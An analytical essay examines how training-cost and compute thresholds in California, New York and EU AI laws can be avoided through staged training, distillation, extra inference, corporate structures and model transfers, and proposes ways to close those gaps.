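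Even a teacher model that cost ten times the published R1 figure would raise the total to only about $8.5 million. Research is probably a much larger omission. If final runs took the same share of R&D computing at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, $5.6 million of final training would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments and the ratios cover whole companies rather than single models. *Practical Principles* is right that the narrow count leaves out a great deal, but research would have been a better example than the teacher model.

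The post-training figure also looks incomplete. To prepare V3's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as code and mathematics, used them to generate solutions, and kept the good ones. The full dataset had 1.5 million examples. Creating about 800,000 examples for R1 took 5,000 GPU-hours, the same number the V3 report gives for all of post-training. V3's 5,000 hours are therefore unlikely to cover the expert models and data generation as well as the training itself. The R1 table also omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips.

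### Rival rules for what to count

*Practical Principles* says a developer should count all the technical costs and computation that go into a model, with two exceptions. The count includes data preparation, teacher models, and versions the developer trained but did not release.

Resources that others have released for free do not count. Their cost is often impossible to trace, and because anyone can use them, their use shows little about what a particular developer has added. To stop a developer from releasing its own half-finished model and then treating it as free, the paper suggests still counting anything the same developer released within, for example, six months before the new project began. *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates how hard costs can be to trace. Some of the web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those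 models' knowledge. DeepSeek says it collected these pages by ordinary web crawling, and it could hardly have worked out what the answers cost OpenAI to generate.

Work done only to reduce risks to society does not count either, unless it also makes the model more capable. The paper's examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks.

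The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, proposed a narrower count in 2024. According to *Practical Principles*, its guidance would count only end-to-end training, let the method of calculation vary with context, and exclude discarded branches and recomputation. In recomputation, chips delete intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Excluding it lowers an operation count but may not change a dollar figure based on GPU-hours, because the developer pays for the time either way. Excluding discarded branches lowers both figures and would allow the developer with five $30 million versions to report only one.

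One argument for the narrower approach is consistency. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* treats training computation as a useful proxy until better measures of capability are ready, and says such thresholds are meant to help apply safety measures consistently and objectively. Two auditors are more likely to agree on the length of one training run than on which of many experiments contributed to it.

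The EU's computation threshold is closer to the broad approach. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its recitals, which explain how to read the Act, list synthetic data generation and fine-tuning alongside pre-training. A developer that moved work from the final run into data generation would gain much less under the EU threshold than under New York's 2025 definition.

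### Shared research and the safety exemption

Counting everything is difficult mainly because research rarely contributes to only one model. *Practical Principles* accepts that some ambiguity is inevitable when a developer does basic research and uses the results later. This ambiguity can determine whether a model is covered.

Suppose a company spends $500 million on shared research and trains five models, one with a final run of $60 million and four with final runs of $10 million each. If it divides the research equally, the large model costs $160 million and the small ones $110 million each, so all five are above the threshold. If it divides the research in proportion to the final runs, the large model costs $360 million and the small ones $60 million each, so only the large one is covered. Both methods are defensible, and a developer would prefer the second.

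A law could avoid the problem by applying the threshold to a developer's total spending on R&D computing in a year. *Practical Principles* mentions regulating developers or families of similar models instead of individual models, though its reason is that closely related models often behave alike. MiniMax and Z.ai reported company-wide figures in their listing documents, so some companies already produce this number. But a company-wide threshold would also cover a developer that spends $110 million on many small models, none of them near the frontier. To prevent this, the law would need to keep a computation test that at least one of the developer's models must meet.

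A rule that counts everything would also leave some developers unsure of their duties until late in a project, because they cannot know at the start how many experiments will fail. The cost of a planned final run is easier to estimate in advance, from its length and the number of chips.

The safety exemption is open to abuse because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. DeepSeek used it for alignment, meaning to make the model behave as intended, and found that it also significantly improved V3's results on subjective evaluations. A developer could present this as safety work, although it would fail the requirement that exempt work must not raise capability. In R1's reinforcement learning, questions about harmlessness made up less than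 a tenth of the prompts and were in the same dataset as questions about helpfulness, so somebody would have to decide what share of the computing time was for safety.

*Practical Principles* would make developers justify each exemption in a report that an auditor could check. A narrower exemption would be easier to enforce. It could cover tests for dangerous capabilities and the removal of illegal material, but no training that changes the model's weights. Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests would then count towards the threshold. That would be a drawback for a developer whose costs are at $98 million, but would make no difference to one well above or below the threshold.

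### When the computing moves to use

A developer can also spend less on training and more on each answer, by having the model work through a problem for longer or produce many answers and select the best. This computing happens after release, so neither state's cost test included it.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference computation than normal can replace about 100 times the training computation. Performance usually stops improving beyond that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference may replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training. The estimate comes largely from a 2023 Epoch AI study that Villalobos co-wrote. In one of the underlying experiments, drawing ten times as many answers from a model helped about as much as training it with five times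 the computation.

If the main estimate is right, a developer could replace the $140 million baseline run with a run of 10^24 operations that costs $1.4 million. It would then spend more on computation each time someone used the model. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that normal inference computation grows with the square root of training computation. On that assumption, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses about 10^11 operations per request, and one trained with 10^26 uses about 10^12. Multiplying the smaller model's operations per request by 100 to 1,000 gives 10^13 to 10^14, which is 10 to 100 times as many as the larger model needs.

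The developer saves about $139 million in training. But if running the larger model over its lifetime would have cost more than about $15 million, even a tenfold increase in that cost cancels the saving. OpenAI's inference bill for 2024 was $1.8 billion, so a company with as many users would spend far more than it saved. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the economics may discourage this kind of avoidance. It makes more sense for a developer that expects few but valuable requests, such as one that keeps a model for its own research.

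Results from reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, confirm that extra inference helps, but DeepSeek's experiments do not show how much training the extra inference replaced. Guo and colleagues raised R1-Zero's score on the mathematics competition from 77.9% to 86.7% by taking the most common of several answers. When DeepSeek trained an older model on data derived from R1, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers became about twice as long. Neither experiment included a larger model that reached the same score through more pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos say that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure these savings.

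The DeepSeek results also show that inference does not entirely replace training. R1-Zero learned to use long answers through reinforcement learning. A definition that includes this stage would count its cost, which was small at DeepSeek's prices.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting inference above the normal level into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. This would be difficult to combine with a dollar test that fixes the price at the start of training, because the developer would have to predict how its customers will use the model. A developer that releases the weights for anyone to download may never find out how much computing people use for each answer.

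## Can a developer restart the count by building on an earlier model?

Developers often build on existing models by training them further, enlarging them, or training new models on their answers. Each method uses computation that somebody has already paid for. If a $100 million training-cost threshold ignores that earlier spending, a developer can spend more than $100 million in total while keeping each stage below the threshold.

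### Training in stages

In staged training, each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations for $80 million, then some months later continues training it with another 0.7 × 10^26 operations for $70 million. (This assumes a price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, which is lower than in the baseline.) The finished model has used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million. A single run of that size would have exceeded both limits in the California and New York bills, but neither stage reaches either limit alone.

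SB 1047's fine-tuning clause does not apply to this model. The continued training is well above the clause's minimums of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, but the clause applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and the $80 million base model was not covered. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning would have counted in California only if the starting model had exceeded 10^26 operations.

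The bill's main test might still have covered a model built on an earlier, uncovered one. That test applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which fairly describes the finished model, and Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read the $100 million as including a developer's own fine-tuning costs. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), fine-tuning means adjusting the weights of a model that is already covered. Continued training of an uncovered model is therefore not "fine-tuning" in the bill's sense, and a court could have treated it as ordinary training and added the stages together.

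An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a California State Assembly committee analysis, defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of any trained model. Under that wording, the developer could have argued that its second stage was fine-tuning and that the bill's specific rule for fine-tuning did not apply. The later definition weakened this argument, perhaps by accident. However, the bill also defined a developer as someone who performs a model's "initial training" and priced computing at a single start date, which both suggest one run. Because the bill was vetoed, no court will decide the point.

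New York's 2025 text is more favourable to the developer. The finished model probably meets the computation test, because nothing limits the operations to a single run, but the cost test counts only "the final training run". If that means the continued training, the model's compute cost is $70 million. After three more stages of the same size, the developer would have spent $360 million and the compute cost would still be $70 million. Earlier versions of the bill, which counted all compute used in training, would have covered the model after its second stage.

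The attorney general could reply that the stages are one run with a pause. The Act does not define a run, and the term has no clear technical definition either. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. Training that resumes after a week with more of the same data looks like one run, while training that resumes with a new dataset after six months and a public release looks like two. A developer could arrange the longer gap to avoid the Act, but many developers have release schedules like that anyway, so it would be hard to show that avoidance was the purpose.

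California's SB 53 counts operations from both the original training run and later modifications, according to Gluck, so it has no such gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) specifies that these modifications include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The finished model's total is therefore 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. New York's amended law uses the same counting method.

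The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so the base model would already be above it. If the example is scaled down by ten, a company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^25 operations and continues with 0.7 × 10^25. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, later training by the original provider is always part of the same model's lifecycle, not a new model. The two stages therefore total 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

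A different rule applies if an unrelated company does the continued training. That company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Here it uses 87.5%, so it takes on a provider's duties. This rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

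| Rule | Base model (0.8 × 10^26, $80m) | After continued training by the same developer (1.5 × 10^26, $150m) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Disputed: covered only if the main test adds the stages |
| RAISE Act as passed | Not covered | Not covered if the second stage alone is the final run ($70m) |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered, as the same model |

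The EU's lifecycle rule is the simplest answer to staging because it depends on who did the training and needs no definition of a run. Its drawback is that a model's total can only rise, so a company that updates one model every month for years will eventually cross the threshold, even if no single update matters much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, warns that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

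Adding the stages together in a dollar test also requires deciding which date's prices to use. The developer in the example values each stage at the price when that stage began. New York's text refers to the price "at the start of training such model", which could mean the start of the first stage for both. If rents had fallen by a third between the starts of the two stages, the second stage would cost about $105 million at the older price.

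### What a cumulative rule demands of downstream firms

A cumulative rule is harder to follow for firms that build on other companies' models. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Curl (2025) gives the example of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, but Alibaba did not disclose how much computation it used to train them. A firm that fine-tunes Qwen may therefore be unable to tell whether the total computation exceeds 10^26 operations, and a regulator would have the same difficulty.

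Curl points out that the rule could also cover unlikely companies. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively, and if it fine-tuned the model for customer service and Alibaba's pre-training counted, Airbnb might technically be a frontier developer under SB 53. But if the earlier computation did not count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which sell applications built on language models, could fine-tune open models and offer near-frontier AI with little oversight. Curl suggests a cumulative count that applies only to companies with a substantial AI development business, but concedes that this also has ambiguities.

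SB 53 may already exclude Airbnb. In Gluck's summary, a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model and intends to use at least 10^26 operations on it. If those operations have to be the developer's own, fine-tuning Qwen for customer service would fall far short of the threshold. The developer in the staged example would still be covered, because it did all 1.5 × 10^26 operations itself. But this reading would also exempt the application companies, which is the gap that Curl fears.

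A dollar test would make the tracing harder. The Commission's guidelines note that training computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so an outsider can estimate it if the developer has published both. To estimate the cost, the outsider also needs the chip type, the utilisation and the month training began.

The EU guidelines have a fallback for firms that don't know the original model's computation and cannot estimate it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, another law firm's guide, such a firm should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. At the baseline's prices, those thresholds come to about $4.7 million and $47,000. A firm can check its own spending against them without knowing what Alibaba spent, but it may not know which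 one applies.

A firm that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, whereas one that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects firms to pass the one-third mark only in exceptional cases. That is plausible for customer-service software, but the amount of computation a firm can add without passing the mark grows with the amount used to train the original model. An outside firm could add almost 2 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 6 × 10^26 without becoming a provider, even though that is more computation than the developer in the staged example used in total.

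### How much computation can reuse save?

Adding up the cost of every stage stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting a run. But building on an earlier model may also be more efficient than starting again, in which case even an accurate total understates the model's capability compared with one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the savings from several techniques for computation thresholds, and their percentages apply equally to dollars at a fixed price per operation.

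**Fine-tuning.** Pistillo and Villalobos want to count fine-tuning only when it amounts to retraining in disguise. Routine fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of pre-training, and there is far too much of it for regulators to track: Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training with a detectable effect. They took data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how performance improves with computation, in which a model's prediction error varied by about 1%. On that basis, they needed a 2% fall in error to be 95% confident of a real improvement. In the paper's scaling law, error falls with computation raised to the power 0.15, so the extra computation required is:

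0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, or 14.4% more

They rounded this up to 15% and recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds that share of the original training, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Including the aggregate stops a developer from splitting the work into runs of 14% each. In the staged example, the continued training is 87.5% of the original, so it would count in full.

The 15% figure is a weak measure of capability because it comes from pre-training data, while fine-tuning uses data chosen to produce particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a claim that one method greatly improved results with 0.1% to 1% of pre-training computation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose mathematics score rose fivefold for less than 4% of V3's GPU-hours, would also have been exempt. The figure makes more sense as an administrative cut-off, since the most a developer could leave out is 15%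 of the original training. However, the paper wrongly claims that the rule would bring models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations up to the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15% more training takes such a model only to about 1.7 × 10^25.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model reuse can yield up to about a tenfold saving. They count distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher, as reuse, along with two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents help a new agent learn a task from scratch. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier agents to train a new one quickly.

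The evidence for distillation consists mostly of comparisons between students and their teachers. Orca, a language model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's computation. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, while DistilBERT was only 40% smaller. These figures show how small a student can be, but not how much computation it saved, because that depends on how much an equally capable model would have needed without a teacher. Where the paper compares distilled models with equally capable models trained without a teacher, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation.

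The two other methods have better evidence. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation reduced computation by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the earlier agent, but only by a factor of two to five when the goal was to surpass it. A developer at the frontier usually wants to surpass its last model, so the lower range is more relevant. These results come from reinforcement-learning agents, and it is uncertain whether they carry over to large language models.

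In **model expansion**, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it already works. The range of 20% to 76% comes from several studies of different techniques. One technique saved 44.7% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium, both small language models by current standards. Another saved 76% on the image model DeiT-B, 39.2% on BERT-Base and 59.9% on a small GPT model. None of the models in these studies was trained with anywhere near 10^26 operations.

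Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to reflect the savings, from 10^26 operations to 10^25 for reused models and to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25 for expanded ones. But estimates of the savings vary too widely to support this adjustment. If the $70 million second stage were a model expansion, it would replace a from-scratch run costing about $90 million at a saving of 22%, or $175 million at a saving of 60%, so the choice of estimate would decide whether the model was above $100 million.

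Lowering the threshold for developers that reuse a model would also be inconsistent, since nobody proposes lowering it for a developer that gets more from each dollar by inventing a better training method. The stronger complaint about reuse is that the count omits the earlier model's cost, which the law can fix by adding that cost back. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Applied to staged training and expansion, this rule restores the base model's cost without requiring an estimate of the savings from reuse.

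Distillation is a harder case because the teacher's training updated the teacher's parameters, and the student may share none of them. Curl warns that a developer could train a large teacher, distil it into a smaller model with frontier capabilities, and keep that model outside SB 53. Training the teacher would still make the developer a frontier developer, but SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, and the student would not be one. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's computation too.

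### New York's distillation clause

The RAISE Act as passed covered distillation, which the New York State Senate's text defines as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or a larger model's output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce given answers. The clause applies even if the developer never released the larger model, or teacher, so a developer can't avoid the Act by using what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher unless the smaller model falls below the $5 million minimum.

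The Act counts training as distillation only if the student is "smaller" than its teacher, so training a student of the same size doesn't qualify. If DeepSeek built V3's internal R1 teacher on V3's own base, the two were the same size and the distillation clause would not have applied. The Act also doesn't specify how to measure size. An outside firm that uses a commercial model as a teacher often doesn't know how many parameters that model has, so it cannot tell whether its own model is smaller.

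A teacher model that only grades answers also falls outside the definition, at least on its most natural reading. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how developers use one model to judge another's outputs during reinforcement learning. The student produces its own answers, and the teacher's scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens. Reinforcement learning is usually distinguished from supervised learning, so the clause would not cover it. If the developer instead kept the answers with the best scores and trained the student to reproduce them, the method would be supervised and the clause would probably apply, even though the teacher would still only be grading answers.

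The definition sets no minimum share of training data that must come from the teacher, so a model that learned one answer in a thousand from a frontier model might count as distilled. A developer may not know that those answers are in its data, as with the OpenAI output in V3's web data. The clause covers only models with capabilities similar to the teacher's, but the Act has no test for similarity. It is unclear whether a student that matches its teacher at programming but is much weaker elsewhere would count. The developer would also need to know whether the teacher's final training run cost more than $100 million, and if another company trained the teacher, it may never have disclosed the cost.

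The clause also leaves a gap for models distilled in two steps. It covers only a model distilled from a frontier model "as defined in paragraph (a)", meaning one that met the main $100 million test. A distilled model qualifies as a frontier model under paragraph (b) instead. A developer could therefore distil a frontier model into an intermediate one and use the intermediate model's answers to train a third. The clause would not cover the third model, however much of the first model's ability it retained, unless a court treated the two steps as one. Some ability would probably be lost in the process.

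### The $20 million distillation

A firm whose only model is a $20 million distillation would have had no duties under the Act. The model would have counted as a frontier model, but the firm would have been $80 million short of the aggregate spending threshold for a large developer.

The final-run definition makes the aggregate test even harder to meet. A distiller may pay another company millions of dollars for answers, but those payments count only if the answers are part of the final run. The cost of training the teacher model does not count either, because the distiller did not spend it.

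In practice, the clause mainly covers companies that have already trained a frontier model. A laboratory that spent $140 million on a teacher model is a large developer, and if it distils the teacher into a $20 million model, it must prepare a safety protocol for that model too. This is a sensible way to stop a laboratory from avoiding the requirement by releasing only distilled models. The clause does very little about firms that distil another company's model, which caused a political dispute in 2026.

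### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gives Anthropic's breakdown: about 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

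CNAS considers this a serious threat. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even divided among three companies, this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for the supervised fine-tuning of DeepSeek-R1. That is an exaggeration, because an equal division gives each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much. The division was also far from equal, and in proportion to its exchanges, DeepSeek would have received only about 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion used for fine-tuning.

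Sokhansanj doubts that distillation contributes as much as those alarmed by it believe. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies, yet it makes some of China's most powerful models. He suggests that its use of Claude may have been closer to ordinary industry practice, and quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Musk acknowledged that his company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Sokhansanj wants the government to study whether distillation advances models near the frontier or mainly helps smaller ones.

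His comparison is suggestive, but it covers only the activity that one provider detected. DeepSeek could have learned from other companies' models, or from Claude through accounts that Anthropic missed. CNAS has evidence that the distillers valued the data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. CNAS also reasons that competitive firms would not spend money on distillation if it did not pay off. This shows that the firms expected a benefit, but not how large it was. CNAS accepts that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which it says would take runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

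Training on this much data is cheap, however much it contributes. At the cost per token that DeepSeek reported for pre-training V3, training a model of V3's size on all 400 billion tokens would cost about $144,000. If a developer could treat that stage as the final training run, its cost would be far below New York's $5 million minimum. The clause would apply only if the final run also included the student's pre-training.

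To enforce such a clause, a regulator would have to prove that one model learned from another. The teacher model's provider can see the requests, but not what the customer did with the answers. The student model's developer has the training data, but also has a reason to be vague about its sources. CNAS reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and that distillers can also reach the same model through several cloud companies. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts, so the model's developer may see only part of the traffic.

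Similar answers are poor evidence that one model was built on another, since both may have been trained on the same web pages. Continued training is easier to prove because the new model starts as a copy of the old one's weights. A regulator that obtained both sets of weights could compare them, although long retraining would make them less similar. A distilled model need not share any weights with its teacher, so the best evidence of its origin is the developer's own record of where its training data came from. If a laboratory distils its own model, its records should cover both teacher and student, but if an outsider does the distilling, a regulator might have only account logs in somebody else's name.

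## Can the spending be moved to another company or another country?

One company holds all the spending records when a developer builds on its own earlier model, but not when a second company trains part of the model, or trains all of it and sells it. A training-cost threshold applies to a developer, so someone has to decide who the developer is before adding up the cost.

The model from the staged-training example, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million, is a convenient test.

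### Who is the developer?

SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 53 place duties on a "person" who trains a model, but describe that person differently. In SB 1047, a developer is a person that "performs the initial training" of a covered model. The RAISE Act's final text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), refers to a person that "has trained" a frontier model. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it.

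In the two bills with cost tests, "person" means more than a single company. The California Legislature defined it to include partnerships, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". New York used the same words. SB 53 does not define the term. The table shows who would most naturally be the developer if two companies shared the work on the $150 million model.

| Arrangement | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 |
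|---|---|---|---|
| Two subsidiaries each supply half of one run | Both together, as a group acting in concert | Both together, as a group acting in concert | Unclear: neither uses 10^26 operations, but the parent may have "initiated" the run |
| A joint venture trains the model | The joint venture | The joint venture | The joint venture |
| A contractor trains the model and sells it | The contractor | The contractor, then the buyer if it receives all the rights | The contractor, and perhaps the buyer |
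| One company openly releases an $80m base model and another finishes it for $70m | Disputed | Nobody, if the last stage alone is the final run | Unclear: the result is a frontier model, but neither company used 10^26 operations |

Splitting the payment for a training run between companies does not help under the main test in either bill, which measures the model's total cost regardless of who paid. If two subsidiaries each supply $75 million of computing, the model still costs $150 million. But New York's $100 million aggregate test measures what a person has spent, and each subsidiary has spent only $75 million. Taken separately, neither is a large developer, so nobody owes any duties for the model.

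The words "acting in concert" probably prevent a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Two subsidiaries that follow their parent's training plan are acting in concert in any ordinary sense, and the parent's budgets would show the coordination. But neither bill defines the phrase, and a court might hesitate to treat companies with their own managers and contracts as one.

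SB 53 has a more precise rule for corporate groups, but it covers only revenue. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The law adds the revenue of all affiliates together, so a group cannot avoid the $500 million test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. It does not add up their computation, so in the example, where each subsidiary uses 0.75 × 10^26 operations, the group may contain no frontier developer unless the parent counts as having initiated the run. A cost threshold could prevent this by counting what a developer has spent "together with its affiliates", a phrase SB 53 already uses for revenue.

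A cost test handles joint ventures better than a revenue test does. Suppose two companies with sales of $10 billion each set up a joint venture, own half of it each, and have it train the model. Under both bills, the joint venture is a person and the model's full $150 million cost counts, however the owners split it. Under SB 53, the joint venture is a frontier developer, but it has no revenue of its own in its first year. It is a large frontier developer only if one of the owners "controls" it, and the law does not define control. If owning half is not enough, the joint venture has lighter duties despite the size of its owners.

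### Selling a finished model

A company could also pay a contractor to train the model and then buy it. Under SB 1047, the contractor would have been the developer because it performed the initial training. The buyer would have become a developer only if its fine-tuning exceeded the bill's separate limits. Some duties would have disappeared with the sale. For example, the bill required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, but after the sale no developer would have controlled this one.

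New York's lawmakers addressed this with a transfer clause. If a person transfers "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and keeps none of those rights, the recipient becomes the large developer. The buyer of the $150 million model would then have the same duties as if it had trained the model itself.

The clause comes right after the exemption for universities doing academic research, and Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, presents it as a limit on that exemption. Legislators probably wanted it for that purpose. Without it, a university could train a model under the exemption and hand it to a company, which would have no duties because it had trained nothing. The clause applies to transfers by any person, not just universities.

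The clause is easy to avoid because it applies only when every right is transferred. Suppose a university trains the model, gives a company an exclusive commercial licence, and keeps the right to use the model in its own research. Because the university kept a right, the company does not become the large developer, and the university is exempt as long as its work counts as academic research. The attorney general could argue that training a commercial product for a company is not academic research. That argument may well succeed, but it requires proving the university's purpose, which is harder than proving who holds a licence.

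A retained right does less damage with an ordinary contractor, because the contractor remains responsible. However, the buyer's position depends on the contractor's cost assessment, since New York's text leaves that assessment to "the person doing the training". If the contractor puts the cost at $98 million, the buyer receives a model that is not a frontier model and has good reason not to ask how the figure was reached. The clause also does not cover unfinished models. A contractor that sells an $80 million base model for the buyer to complete has not transferred a frontier model.

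SB 53 has no transfer clause. A contractor with $200 million in annual revenue could train a model for an unrelated company with $10 billion, and only the contractor's revenue would count. The buyer might be considered to have "initiated the training" by ordering it, but that phrase may cover only developers that have started a run and not yet finished it.

New York's 2026 replacement also drops the transfer clause, but it requires some disclosure of ownership. Under A. 9449, the New York State Assembly version introduced in January, a large frontier developer must file a statement with a state office and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. This would help the office trace a model through a chain of related companies. But a small contractor does not have to file,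 so the office may never learn of a sale like the one in the example.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes a simpler approach to contractors, in which developers count the costs they incur through "activities, purchases, and partnerships", including work they outsource. The buyer would count the training it paid for, regardless of who did it or what rights the contractor kept. The paper adds that when a developer buys outside services, the amount of computation may be unknown, but the payment is easy to audit. That is true when the companies are unrelated, but if they share an investor, the payment may be a related-party price, and the regulator would again need market prices to value the work.

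### The corporate-formalities clause

Even if the law identifies the right developer, that developer may be unable to pay the penalty. A corporate group could place its model in a subsidiary that owns little else and let the subsidiary take on the legal duties. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety could reach 10% of the model's computing cost, or $15 million for the model in the example. A subsidiary with $1 million in the bank could not pay that.

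SB 1047 required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the whole penalty from any of them. The attorney general first had to prove both that the companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the structure hindered the recovery of penalties or damages or the obtaining of a court order.

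The corporate-formalities clause was in the bill that Newsom vetoed, and an earlier New York Senate print of the RAISE Act contained it almost word for word. The final print dropped it, along with a companion clause that voided contracts shifting liability to a developer's customers. In their place, legislators added a sentence that preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or entity is responsible for a harm. Neither SB 53 nor A. 9449 has a corporate-formalities clause, but A. 9449 keeps the added sentence.

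The loss of that provision matters more in New York because of the transfer clause. A developer could transfer every right in its model to a poorly funded subsidiary and then take back a licence to use it. The subsidiary would become the large developer under the 2025 text, and the parent could argue that it no longer was one. A court might treat the licence as a right the parent had kept, or hold the parent liable under general company law, which the Act leaves in place. But the attorney general would have to win one of those arguments without the provision that legislators wrote for this purpose.

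Restoring the clause would not stop a group from dividing its spending to stay below a threshold. The clause makes affiliates share liability for a violation, and a group that stays below the threshold has not committed one. To prevent this, a legislature would need an anti-avoidance rule, which disregards arrangements made to escape a law. The rule could treat several companies as one developer if a main purpose of dividing the work was to keep each below $100 million. That purpose would be hard to prove because companies also set up subsidiaries for tax, financing and hiring reasons.

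### Partners with and without a contract

The hardest arrangement to catch is when one company openly releases an unfinished model and another finishes it. *Practical Principles* exempts other developers' free releases, so the company that finishes the $150 million model would report only its own $70 million.

The paper's remedy is to count several legal entities "in formal partnership" as one developer. Its six-month rule on a developer's own open releases then applies to the partners jointly. If the two companies have signed an agreement, the $80 million base model counts as their own recent release, and the total is $150 million.

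If the companies have no agreement, they are separate developers, the base model counts as another company's free release, and the counted spending returns to $70 million. *Practical Principles* acknowledges in a footnote that its definition prevents such splitting only if the companies have a formal agreement. This also gives companies a reason to avoid formal agreements.

Still, without a contract, the first company spends $80 million on a model that all its competitors can download, and it has no right to anything in return. The second company could pay it back, but the payment would be evidence of a partnership. The second company could also release the finished model openly, but then neither company would have anything exclusive to sell. The plan makes more sense if one investor owns 30% of each company, because the investor gains when either succeeds and no money has to pass between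 the companies. A 30% stake may not give the investor control of either company, in which case they are not affiliates.

The phrase "acting in concert" in the California and New York bills does not require a contract, so it covers more than formal partnerships. The attorney general could look for signs of an understanding, such as early access to the base model, or a training plan for the second stage that was written before the first company released anything. Without such evidence, the second company looks the same as any business that downloads an open model and improves it. The law should not treat every such business as a partner of the original developer, because many of them have coordinated with nobody.

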